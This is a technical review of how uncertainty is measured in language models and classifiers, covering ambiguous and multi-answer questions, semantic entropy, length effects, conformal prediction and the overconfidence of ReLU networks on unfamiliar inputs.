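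*MAQA* reports a result that fits this account: moving from single-answer to multi-answer questions reduced AUROC significantly more on the paper's own dataset than on AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions. The paper's explanation is that most ambiguous questions still require a single answer, so the model's probabilities don't have to spread.

The explanation for questions with several right answers fits stated confidence less well. A model can state 95% confidence that Latvia is a Baltic state even though Estonia would be an equally good answer, so its stated confidence needn't fall as the number of good answers grows. Yet stated confidence had the largest drop in PRR, from 0.764 to 0.076 for the larger Llama and from 0.855 to 0.295 for GPT-4.1. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that stated confidence can be too high on such questions, by an amount that varies by model. On unclear questions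 it was the best method for Qwen and the larger Llama, so some models do express doubt about vague questions in their confidence ratings, even though they didn't ask for clarification.

### How far the averages can be trusted

The averages hide large differences between models. When several answers became acceptable, the PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.743 to 0.237 for the larger Llama and from 0.454 to 0.252 for GPT-4.1. It barely changed for Qwen, from 0.533 to 0.530, and rose from 0.611 to 0.640 for the smaller Llama. The two strongest models account for almost nine tenths of the average drop. They also made few mistakes (GPT-4.1 got 28 single-answer and 44 multi-answer questions wrong), so a few badly ranked mistakes can change their PRR a lot. The result is still plausible, because a model that knows more of the valid answers can spread its probability over more of them.

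The drop on unclear questions is harder to interpret, because the definition of a correct response changes. A response to a clear question is correct if it contains a right answer, but a response to an unclear question is correct only if it asks for clarification, points out the ambiguity or declines to answer. Adding the unclear questions therefore raises GPT-4.1's share of incorrect responses from 5% to 53%. PRR adjusts for what random and perfect rejection would achieve on each set, but the task now includes separating clear questions from unclear ones. The prompt may also have made the models seem worse at handling ambiguity than they are, because its instructions to reply in one sentence and "provide only the answer" discourage asking for clarification.

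The study covers only short question answering, and results may differ for translation or summarisation. It also leaves out reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the size of the effects in newer systems is unknown.

### Why one answer makes uncertainty easier to estimate

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why many uncertainty scores work on single-answer questions and fail when several answers are valid. They group answers by meaning, so that answering a question becomes a choice among K classes. The model assigns these classes the probabilities p, and the true distribution is p*. They then split the expected loss:

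CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The left side is the cross-entropy, or total uncertainty. H(p*) is the entropy of the true answers, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p* ‖ p) is the extra loss from using p instead of p*. It counts as epistemic uncertainty and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to represent p*, so better training could in principle remove the whole divergence.

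If only one answer y* is right, H(p*) is zero and the epistemic part reduces to −log p(y*). High entropy in the model's predictions then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty, because no answer, including the right one, can have a very high probability. For example, with three possible answers and an entropy of at least 1 bit, no answer can have a probability above about 0.77, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least about 0.37 bits.

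Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is at most 0.29 bits, one answer has a probability of at least 0.95. That answer is usually right, but if it is wrong, the loss is at least −log₂ 0.05, or 4.32 bits. A model with a low average loss can't make many such mistakes. Suppose its average loss is 0.5 bits and 80% of its predictions have an entropy this low. Then at most 0.5 / (4.32 × 0.8), or about 14%, of those predictions are wrong. This guarantee depends on the average loss on the questions the model receives, so it weakens on unfamiliar text where the loss is higher.

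The argument for ensembles builds on these two results. The mutual information between the answer and the parameters can't exceed the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, so high mutual information implies high entropy. On single-answer questions, high entropy implies high epistemic uncertainty. If each network in the ensemble is accurate, low mutual information also makes low epistemic uncertainty likely.

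All of this depends on there being one right answer. If p* can be any distribution, it could equal the prediction p, making the epistemic uncertainty zero. It could also put all its probability on the answer the model considers least likely, making the epistemic uncertainty at least log K. The epistemic uncertainty therefore cannot be determined from p alone. For example, the two Baltic questions both gave 1.58 bits, but the epistemic uncertainty is 1.58 bits when the user asks about Riga and zero when any Baltic state will do, if the three answers are equally likely.

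Ensembles can fail in the same way. If three networks are each certain of a different Baltic state, their mutual information is as high as it can be, even though their average prediction is exactly right if the three answers are equally likely.

The result about p applies to any score that uses only the model's distribution over answers, such as semantic entropy, and Tomov and colleagues extend it to mutual information in ensembles. The proof doesn't cover probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors, or methods that also analyse the question. For example, the phrase "name one" indicates that a question has several valid answers, and p doesn't contain that information. The proof shows only that misleading cases exist, and experiments are needed to measure how common they are.

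### Testing the theory

To measure epistemic uncertainty, Tomov and colleagues needed to know p*, so they built two datasets with estimates of it. MAQA* has 468 questions from *MAQA*, and AmbigQA* has 2,553 from AmbigQA. AmbigQA lists a separate rewritten question and answer for each interpretation of an ambiguous question (*Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, 2026). Tomov and colleagues reworded the questions to ask for one of the valid answers, so both of their datasets cover questions with several right answers, not unclear questions.

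They estimated p* by counting how often passages in the English Wikipedia state each fact. For "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" they counted 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. They then measured how often each uncertainty score correctly ranked two questions by epistemic uncertainty, where guessing would score 0.5. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B, each as a base model and after instruction training. The single-answer questions came from TriviaQA, a quiz dataset.

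| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information in an ensemble | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Probes of internal vectors | 0.65–0.80 | 0.56–0.65 | 0.56–0.62 |

Tomov and colleagues call performance on the ambiguous datasets near-random. This fits the results on MAQA*, except for the better probes, but it fits less well on AmbigQA*, where many questions have one dominant answer. On the questions with the highest true entropy, many of the scores ranked epistemic uncertainty worse than chance. Reversing the scores would help on those questions but hurt on single-answer ones, so a user would have to know in advance which kind of question they were dealing with.

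Larger models made the problem worse on MAQA*. Semantic entropy's ranking score fell from 0.69 with the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to 0.52 with the 27-billion one, although it rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA. Small models often lack the answers and produce a wide mix of guesses, so high entropy is still a sign of missing knowledge. Larger models come closer to the true distribution of answers, so more of their entropy is due to the number of good answers. This supports the same explanation for Goloburda and colleagues' finding that the strongest models lost the most. On AmbigQA*, however, size made little difference.

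The estimates of p* are open to question, because how often Wikipedia mentions fuel is not obviously the right probability for a model to give "fuel" as its answer. Tomov and colleagues got similar distributions from two other text collections, and allowing for uncertainty in the counts made the scores perform slightly worse. They acknowledge, though, that nobody has shown that language models approach these frequencies as training data grow. The single-answer baseline also includes some ambiguous questions. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, put the share of ambiguous questions in TriviaQA at about 16%.

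A bigger issue is that the two papers count different things as failures. Suppose a model is asked to name a Baltic state and answers "Latvia" with probability 0.98 and each of the other two with probability 0.01. Every answer it can give is right, so Goloburda and colleagues would find no errors. By Tomov and colleagues' definition, its epistemic uncertainty is about 2.9 bits, because it should have given each state a probability of one third. The first measure suits a user who needs one correct answer, while the second is more relevant when the probabilities themselves matter, such as when a doctor wants to know how likely each of several diagnoses is. The near-random scores on MAQA* therefore don't show that uncertainty scores are equally bad at detecting wrong answers.

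### Calibration when annotators disagree

Classifiers face a similar problem when people disagree about the right label. Datasets usually keep one "gold" label per text, often the majority vote. ChaosNLI (Nie et al., 2020) has 100 human labels for each natural language inference example, so it shows how often people disagree.

When annotators disagree, the choice of gold label can determine which classifier looks calibrated. Suppose that for every sentence pair in a test set, 60 of 100 annotators say that the hypothesis follows from the premise and 40 say that it is undetermined. One classifier matches the annotators by giving these labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while a second gives the majority label a probability of 1. If the gold label is the majority vote, both classifiers are always right. The first then has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.4, because its confidence is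 only 0.6, and the second has an ECE of zero. If the gold label instead comes from one randomly chosen annotator, both are right about 60% of the time, so the first has an ECE of about zero and the second of about 0.4. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), Baan and colleagues argued against measuring calibration by the majority label in such cases and proposed comparing the classifier's probabilities with the annotators' distribution on each example.

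Comparing a classifier's probabilities with annotators' labels on each example matters because expected calibration error (ECE) averages over many examples. Suppose 90% of annotators choose the majority label on half the examples and 60% do on the other half. A classifier that always gives that label a probability of 0.75 is calibrated against randomly chosen annotators, but on every example its probability differs from the share of annotators who chose the label by 15 percentage points.

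*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses the entropy of the annotators' labels as the true ambiguity of a text. A 60–40 split gives 0.97 bits. This works only with enough annotators. When opinion on a text is split 60–40, three annotators will all agree 28% of the time, making the measured ambiguity zero. Annotators also make careless mistakes, which this measure counts as ambiguity.

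### Asking what the question means

Comparing a model's answers to several clarifications of a question can reveal that the question is unclear. Earlier methods of this kind count the entropy that remains after clarification as epistemic. Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, object to this label, because an outcome can remain random even after a perfect clarification. They split the total entropy into three parts:

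total = specification + residual aleatoric + epistemic

Specification uncertainty is the entropy that clarifying the question is expected to remove. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the entropy that would remain, and epistemic uncertainty is the disagreement between different models. If a model knows the Baltic capitals and considers all three equally likely to be "that city", its entropy is 1.58 bits before clarification and zero afterwards, so all of it is specification uncertainty. "Name one of the Baltic states" needs no clarification, so all 1.58 bits are residual aleatoric uncertainty. Vashurin and colleagues write that only abstaining avoids the risk from residual aleatoric uncertainty. That is true if the system has to predict a particular outcome, but not if any Baltic state is an acceptable answer.

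On AmbigQA, specification uncertainty distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the models, while total entropy without clarifications did no better than chance. The advantage was smaller on 1,000 questions paired with deliberately damaged versions, where specification uncertainty detected the damage with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 and ordinary entropy with 0.73 to 0.78. How well ordinary scores detect unclear questions therefore depends on how the questions are unclear.

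Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that generating answers is unnecessary for detecting ambiguity and can be misleading. If each interpretation has its own single answer, the answers add no information about ambiguity beyond what the interpretations contain. A model that doesn't know the answers may respond the same way to every interpretation, which hides the ambiguity. For example, if a model gives each Baltic state a probability of one third whatever the city, clarifying the city doesn't change its answers. A model can also make a question seem ambiguous when it isn't, by answering differently after two clarifications that mean the same thing but are worded differently.

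They tested whether a model's knowledge affects these estimates by keeping the clarifications fixed and changing only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, smaller models from the same families were worse at detecting ambiguity, with AUROC up to 4.2 points lower. The questions and clarifications were identical, so the difference must come from the answers.

Their own method generates clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. An optional step estimates how likely each interpretation is. For "When did the series The Office end?", the groups might be the British and American versions. Averaged over three benchmarks, the method reached an AUROC of 0.633, compared with 0.609 for the best method that uses answers. Most of the gain came from questions that ask for a database query, where AUROC rose by about 5 points. On AmbigQA, the best versions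 of the two approaches scored 0.670 and 0.667. The method more clearly reduced computation. Compared with the earlier method of generating and answering clarifications, output fell from 645 to 157 tokens per question on AmbigQA and from 5,073 to 196 on the database questions.

An AUROC of 0.633 is still low, because a clear question scores higher than an ambiguous one more than a third of the time. Nahum and colleagues also leave clear questions with several right answers out of scope. Their method can help a system decide when to ask for clarification, but it doesn't correct the inflated scores on "Name one of the Baltic states".

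### Using ambiguity to predict errors

Staliūnaitė and colleagues keep the existing uncertainty scores but change how a system interprets them. They found that errors become much more common as uncertainty rises on unambiguous questions, but that the error rate changes little with uncertainty on ambiguous ones. They therefore train two error predictors, one for each kind of question, and combine their outputs:

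error score = (1 − a) · E_clear + a · E_ambiguous

Here a is the estimated probability that the question is ambiguous, and E_clear and E_ambiguous are the outputs of the two predictors. A second approach uses a single error predictor and adjusts its score according to how ambiguous the question is.

They tested six uncertainty scores on AmbigQA, TriviaQA and a small set of yes-or-no questions with conflicting evidence. Three of the five models had been trained to give diverse answers or to handle ambiguity. Information about ambiguity improved error prediction across the datasets and model families, raising PRR by more than 10 points (0.10 on the scale used above) for individual scores. The experiments used both human and predicted ambiguity labels. Results with human labels show how much could be gained, but a deployed system would have to rely on predicted ones.

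Those predictions are hard to make from the answers alone. With Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, semantic entropy detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of only 0.54. A classifier trained on vectors from a middle layer of the network reached 0.73, so the network contains information about ambiguity that is largely missing from its answer probabilities. Training such a classifier requires questions already labelled as clear or ambiguous. AmbigQA provides about 10,000 for training. The set with conflicting evidence has only 234, and the same kind of classifier reached just 0.60 on it.

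## Why is uncertainty harder to measure for generated text than for a class label?

A classifier's largest probability can serve directly as its confidence. A language model returns probabilities only for the next token, so measuring its confidence in a whole answer requires combining many of them. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but this product shrinks as the answer gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and a forty-token answer has a probability of about 0.13. A score based on the product makes the longer answer look much less reliable, even though the model gave every token in both answers the same probability.

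### Correcting for length

The usual correction, length normalisation, averages the log-probabilities of the T tokens instead of adding them:

(1/T) · Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_{t−1})

Both answers then get the same score, equivalent to 0.95 per token. Perplexity is based on the same average, so it ranks answers the same way. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that normalising means assuming long answers are on average no more uncertain than short ones. This assumption is sometimes false, and they add that the method has little theoretical justification.

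Averaging word probabilities can also make a longer answer look more certain. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 as a one-word answer. In "The capital of France is Paris", it again gives "Paris" 0.5 and gives each of the other five words 0.99. The model is equally unsure of the city in both cases, but the geometric mean of the word probabilities is 0.50 for the short answer and 0.88 for the long one.

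In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) measured how uncertainty scores change with length in translation, summarisation and school mathematics. When Llama 3.1 8B translated from German to English, uncertainty based on the whole answer's probability rose with length, with a slope of 0.45 on normalised scales. Perplexity and average entropy per token, which are supposed to be free of length effects, fell with length, with slopes of −0.08 and −0.11. Dilution is a plausible reason for this fall. To correct for length, they fit a straight line that predicts uncertainty from length and subtract the prediction from each score. In translation, with quality measured by the learned metric COMET, this raised the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) by an average of 0.09 for sequence probability and 0.05 for perplexity. It made no difference to a score based on the similarity of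 sampled answers.

Subtracting the whole trend makes sense only if longer translations are no worse. Vashurin and colleagues conclude that translation quality is largely independent of length, but 45 of the 72 trends in their appendix are significant at the 5% level. The steepest slope is −0.18, which is small compared with the slope for sequence probability but larger than the slope for perplexity. The quality metrics may also be biased by length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) found such a bias in related metrics that judge translations without a reference, and reduced it on longer passages by training a metric to predict errors per unit of length.

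In mathematics, longer solutions really are wrong more often, so for that task Vashurin and colleagues add the trend in accuracy back into the score. The correction then improved perplexity's PRR by 0.09 but did not improve sequence probability's, presumably because sequence probability already treated long solutions as less reliable. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Devic and colleagues that the length of a reasoning model's intermediate text is by itself a competitive measure of confidence. This makes it hard to tell whether a more elaborate score adds anything to length, so *U-Space* reports results with and without a control for length.

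Normalisation matters less for some scores. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that normalisation caused only small changes, in no consistent direction, for a score that also measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning.

### When the marking is biased too

Length can also distort experiments that compare uncertainty scores, because researchers often mark answers automatically, and the marking can depend on length too. ROUGE-L, a common marking scheme, measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Its F1 version penalises extra words. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, while "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29. With a pass mark of 0.3, the longer answer would be marked wrong even though it is correct. Sequence probability also tends to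 rate longer answers as more uncertain, so the experiment would credit it with detecting an error.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that AUROC becomes biased when marking mistakes correlate with the uncertainty score, while random mistakes only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5. They also compared eight uncertainty methods under seven marking schemes, using four models and four question-answering datasets, and found that the ranking of the methods depended on the marking scheme. Counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty methods under schemes based on shared words or vector similarity, but came last when a language model did the marking.

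Language models also agreed best with human annotators on 450 answers. But a model can still be a biased judge if it also helps compute the uncertainty score, because its judgments and the score may share mistakes.

### Many wordings for one meaning

Class labels exclude one another, but differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with these probabilities:

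| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.4 | Paris |
| "It's Paris" | 0.3 | Paris |
| "The capital is Paris" | 0.1 | Paris |
| "Rome" | 0.2 | Rome |

The entropy over the four strings is 1.85 bits. The answers that mean Paris have a total probability of 0.8, which leaves 0.2 for Rome. The entropy over these two meanings is only 0.72 bits, so most of the original entropy came from differences in phrasing. These differences also lower the measured confidence, since the most likely string has a probability of 0.4 but the most likely meaning has 0.8.

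In practice nobody can list every possible answer. Kuhn and colleagues therefore introduced semantic entropy, which estimates the entropy over meanings from samples:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, often ten.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. A smaller model trained on natural language inference can make this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities in each cluster c to get p(c | x), rescale them to sum to one, and compute −Σ_c p(c | x) log p(c | x).

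Entailment has to hold in both directions because a detailed answer can entail a vague one without meaning the same thing. The entailment check has to include the question because "Paris" alone isn't a statement. If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each cluster can replace p(c | x). For example, seven samples meaning Paris and three meaning Rome give an entropy of 0.88 bits.

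Papers use the name "semantic entropy" for different quantities. The sampling formula in *Semantic Uncertainty* averages −log p(c | x) over the clusters with equal weight, which would give 1.32 bits in the Paris example. The formula in step 3 gives 0.72 bits and comes from a later paper, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024).

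### How well semantic entropy detects errors

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four base models from the OPT family, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. With the largest, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, whose questions are about a supplied passage. Just counting the distinct meanings among ten answers gave AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model produced an average of 3.9 distinct meanings for questions it got wrong and 1.9 for those it got right.

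Farquhar and colleagues extended the test to six chat or instruction-trained models and five datasets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised entropy over strings. A classifier trained to predict errors from the models' internal vectors reached 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy doesn't need to be trained on labelled errors, so it avoids this particular drop on unfamiliar questions.

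These results made semantic entropy a common baseline, but newer scores can outperform it. *Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several scores on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, using twelve answers per question. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.801, while a score based on the variance of the answers' vectors had 0.835. On Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries, the figures were 0.611 and 0.692. Semantic Density also outperformed semantic entropy in Goloburda and colleagues' tests, but only on questions with one right answer.

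One likely reason for the gap in Cox and colleagues' results is that semantic entropy treats any two answers as either identical in meaning or entirely different. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked about the launch of a television service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The clustering separated the two, so semantic entropy wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable. A score based on vectors can count such answers as nearly the same.

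### Repeated errors and long answers

If a model answers "Sydney" ten times when asked for the capital of Australia, its semantic entropy is zero. A method that only measures how much the answers vary cannot distinguish this from ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They exclude errors that a model repeats because, for example, it learned them from its training data.

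How much this exclusion matters depends on how common repeated errors are. Semantic entropy outperformed methods that can also detect other types of error, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest this is because confabulations are a main type. The comparison is weak evidence, since those methods may have been poor detectors. Researchers could estimate the frequency of repeated errors directly by sampling many answers to each question and counting how many of the wrong ones a model gives consistently.

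The clustering step fails on long answers. Two ten-sentence biographies of the same person rarely entail each other, because one may mention the person's family and the other their career. If none of ten sampled biographies entails another, each forms its own cluster. The share-of-samples version then gives an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if every sentence is true.

Farquhar and colleagues score the uncertainty of each claim in a longer text separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and the claim's uncertainty score was the average semantic entropy over its questions. This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. It also located the doubtful claims, which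 a single score for the whole biography can't do. However, it requires several extra generations for every claim, and the test was small.

### The wording of the question

Sampling many answers to one prompt measures how the model responds to that wording. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" and "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?" mean the same thing, but a model may give a different distribution of answers to each. If so, the uncertainty measured on one wording is a poor estimate of the model's uncertainty about the question.

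Cox and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of sampled answers fixed and spreading them over several paraphrases. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, twelve answers to a single wording gave an AUROC of 0.835, and three answers to each of four wordings gave 0.874, so adding a paraphrase was more informative than adding an answer to the same prompt. Paraphrasing didn't reduce accuracy. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, also improved AUROC but reduced accuracy. Cox and colleagues describe the AUROC gains as better calibration, but AUROC measures only discrimination.

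They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023. The table shows AUROC for the variance-based score with twelve answers per question.

| Model | Dataset | One wording | Six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | TriviaQA | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Chat | TriviaQA | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Base | Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat | Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |

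Paraphrasing hardly helped the base model but clearly helped the chat model, closing about half the gap between them. Sensitivity to wording may therefore explain part of the chat model's weaker discrimination, but it can't explain all of it.

Cox and colleagues measured sensitivity to wording directly by splitting the variance of the answers into variation between paraphrases of a question and variation among answers to the same paraphrase. With two paraphrases and six answers to each, variation between paraphrases made up 34% of the total for the base model and 38% for the chat model on TriviaQA, and 26% and 32% on Natural Questions. They calculated that this share would be about 17% if wording made no difference.

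They conclude that post-training makes models more sensitive to wording. The percentages alone don't establish this, because post-training may also make a model's answers to any one prompt more alike, which would raise the share of variance between paraphrases even if the wording mattered no more than before. Reporting the amount of variance between paraphrases and the amount within each prompt would distinguish these possibilities. The comparison also covers only one pair of small models. The section on training objectives discusses how training affects calibrated confidence over meanings.

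### Early tokens affect later ones

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose a model writing about an obscure chemist gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.4 as her birthplace. Once it has generated "Vienna", it may give "Austria" a probability of 0.99. If she was born in Prague, both words are wrong, but only "Vienna" has a low probability. The probability of "Austria" is high because it fits "Vienna", whether or not "Vienna" is right. Averaging the token probabilities then makes the sentence look more reliable than the choice of "Vienna" was.

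Errors can also accumulate when every step is fairly reliable. If each step of a calculation is right 98% of the time when all earlier steps are right, a 50-step calculation is entirely right only 36% of the time. After the first mistake, later steps start from a wrong result, so they are more likely to be wrong too. A model can sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so the chance of a correct final answer may be higher than the chance of a flawless calculation.

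Results from Vashurin and colleagues fit this account. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, accuracy fell as solutions got longer for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. But harder problems also need longer solutions, so difficulty alone could produce the same trend. A cleaner experiment would keep the problem fixed, replace one early step with a wrong one, and measure how much the accuracy and confidence of the later steps change.

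This dependence also means that a thousand tokens from ten answers provide less evidence about the accuracy of a model's probabilities than a thousand independent tokens would, because one early choice can make dozens of later tokens right or wrong together.

### Conformal prediction

Dependence between tokens is a particular problem for conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers instead of one and guarantees how often the set contains the right answer. For a classifier with a 90% guarantee, the method can use 99 labelled examples that the classifier hasn't trained on. Each example gets a score, such as one minus the probability of the true label, and the 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.7, the prediction set for a new input contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3.

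The guarantee requires the examples and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. The new input's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99 at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, although poor probabilities make the sets larger.

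Tokens in generated text aren't exchangeable, because each one depends on those before it. A threshold computed from the tokens in some sentences may therefore be wrong for the next token in others. Whole questions and answers can still be exchangeable if they come from the same source, so some methods build sets of complete answers. These sets don't identify which tokens are reasonable at each step.

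Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, build sets of tokens by giving more weight to similar situations. They store the model's internal vector and score for every token in a collection of reference texts. At each step of generation, they retrieve the 100 stored vectors closest to the current one and weight each by exp(−d²/τ), where d is its distance and τ controls how quickly the weight falls. They then compute the threshold from the weighted scores. The method relies on a result by Barber and colleagues:

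P(y* ∈ C(x*)) ≥ 1 − α − Σ_i w_i ε_i

Here C(x*) is the prediction set, y* is the right token and α is the permitted error rate, 0.1 for a 90% target. The w_i are the normalised weights, and ε_i measures how much the distribution behind stored example i differs from that of the current token. If the last term is 0.05, the guarantee drops from 90% to 85%. The method assumes that similar vectors come from similar distributions, which should keep this term small. But nobody can compute the ε_i in practice, and Ulmer and colleagues note that choosing the weights from the data departs from the assumptions of the original proof. The method therefore needs to be tested empirically.

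The table shows how often the sets contained the right token (the target was 90%) and their average size as a share of the vocabulary. Nucleus sampling is a standard generation method that keeps the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. The entropy-based method, from earlier work by Ravfogel and colleagues, computes one conformal threshold for each group of predictions with similar entropy. The translation model has 400 million parameters and the open-text model 350 million.

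| Method | German–English: coverage | Set size | Open text: coverage | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 92% | 48% | 89% | 5% |
| Entropy-based conformal | 99.5% | 94% | 99% | 90% |
| Nearest-neighbour conformal | 83% | 17% | 94% | 17% |

The entropy-based method meets its target mainly by including almost every token, which makes its sets useless. The nearest-neighbour sets are much smaller, but they miss the target in translation. With a larger translation model of 1.2 billion parameters, their coverage rose to 89% and their size to 25% of the vocabulary. Even 17% of the vocabulary is thousands of tokens, too many for a translator to choose from.

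Ulmer and colleagues also simulated unfamiliar inputs by adding random noise to the models' internal vectors. Coverage stayed close to the target, and in open text generation the sets grew as the noise increased. Natural shifts, such as a new dialect, may change the vectors more systematically, which could make the nearest stored examples misleading.

All the coverage figures come from feeding the models the correct preceding text. When a model generates freely, its own earlier words may be wrong, and there is no single correct next token to check the set against. The experiments therefore don't measure how reliable the sets are after a model has made a mistake.

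## Does the network architecture cause confidence on unfamiliar inputs?

Even when a task has a fixed set of labels and one clear answer, a classifier can be highly confident about inputs that are nothing like its training data. For one common type of network, the architecture guarantees that such inputs exist. However, the proof requires the input's numbers to be arbitrarily large, which isn't possible with text.

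### Why ReLU networks become certain far from the data

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Many networks alternate these units with linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights and add a constant. For example, a classifier with one input x, two classes and two hidden units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), could have a logit for the first class that exceeds the second's by 2·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(−x), which equals 2x. Softmax then gives the first class a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)), or 0.88 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 5. If all the training examples lie between −1 and 1, the classifier is more confident at 5, where it has no data, than anywhere in that range.

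Larger networks behave in the same way. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input, and as long as this pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to

f(x) = Vx + a,

where f(x) contains the logits, V is a matrix and a is a constant vector. Each pattern covers one region of the input space. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, which means that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A point that moves outwards in a straight line therefore can't leave a region and later return to it, so it must eventually stay in one region for good. From then on every logit changes at a constant rate. The fastest-growing logit pulls ahead of the others without limit, and softmax turns this lead into a probability that approaches 1.

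*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) turns this argument into a theorem. For almost every input x and any ε > 0, the network assigns some multiple αx a confidence of at least 1 − ε. The theorem assumes that no two rows of V are identical in any region, so no two logits have the same slopes. Hein et al. consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem, because dividing the logits by 10 only moves the point where the example classifier reaches a confidence of 0.99995 from x = 5 to x = 50. Rejecting low-confidence predictions doesn't help either, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high.

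The theorem also assumes an unbounded input space, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. They also trained image classifiers on batches in which half of the images were noise, with a loss that favours equal probabilities for all classes on the noise. In a stronger version, they searched near each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and trained on that. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets while keeping test error similar. The architecture hadn't changed, so it alone doesn't determine a network's confidence within the range of possible images.

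### What the theorem implies for ensembles and dropout

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) studies what happens to uncertainty scores when one feature of an input grows without limit and the others stay fixed. If V has no zero entries in the region that the input finally reaches in each network, four scores approach constants: the largest softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the average prediction, and the mutual information. The result covers ensembles and dropout sampling as well as single networks, even though the members of an ensemble could disagree about distant inputs. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these methods can't reliably detect OOD inputs.

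The theorem doesn't establish that conclusion, because a constant score can still be high. For example, five networks might each become certain of a class as the input moves away from the data. If all five predict the same class, the mutual information falls to zero and the input looks familiar. If three predict one class and two predict another, the average prediction is (0.6, 0.4) and the mutual information settles at 0.97 bits, close to its maximum for two classes. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, but whether the ensemble detects the input depends on how its members extrapolate.

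Ulmer and Cinà's experiments fit this reading. On synthetic data with two features, they found large areas of the feature space where uncertainty was constant for a single network, dropout and an ordinary ensemble. These areas were less apparent in an ensemble trained to encourage differences between its members. Ulmer and Cinà leave open how the networks' diversity affects the final level of uncertainty.

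### Why the argument doesn't carry over easily to text

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so it has finitely many possible inputs. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that the vectors for these inputs are therefore bounded. A writer can replace the word "bank" with another word, for example, but can't multiply its vector by 50. A text classifier may still become overconfident within those bounds, but the theorem can't prove that it does.

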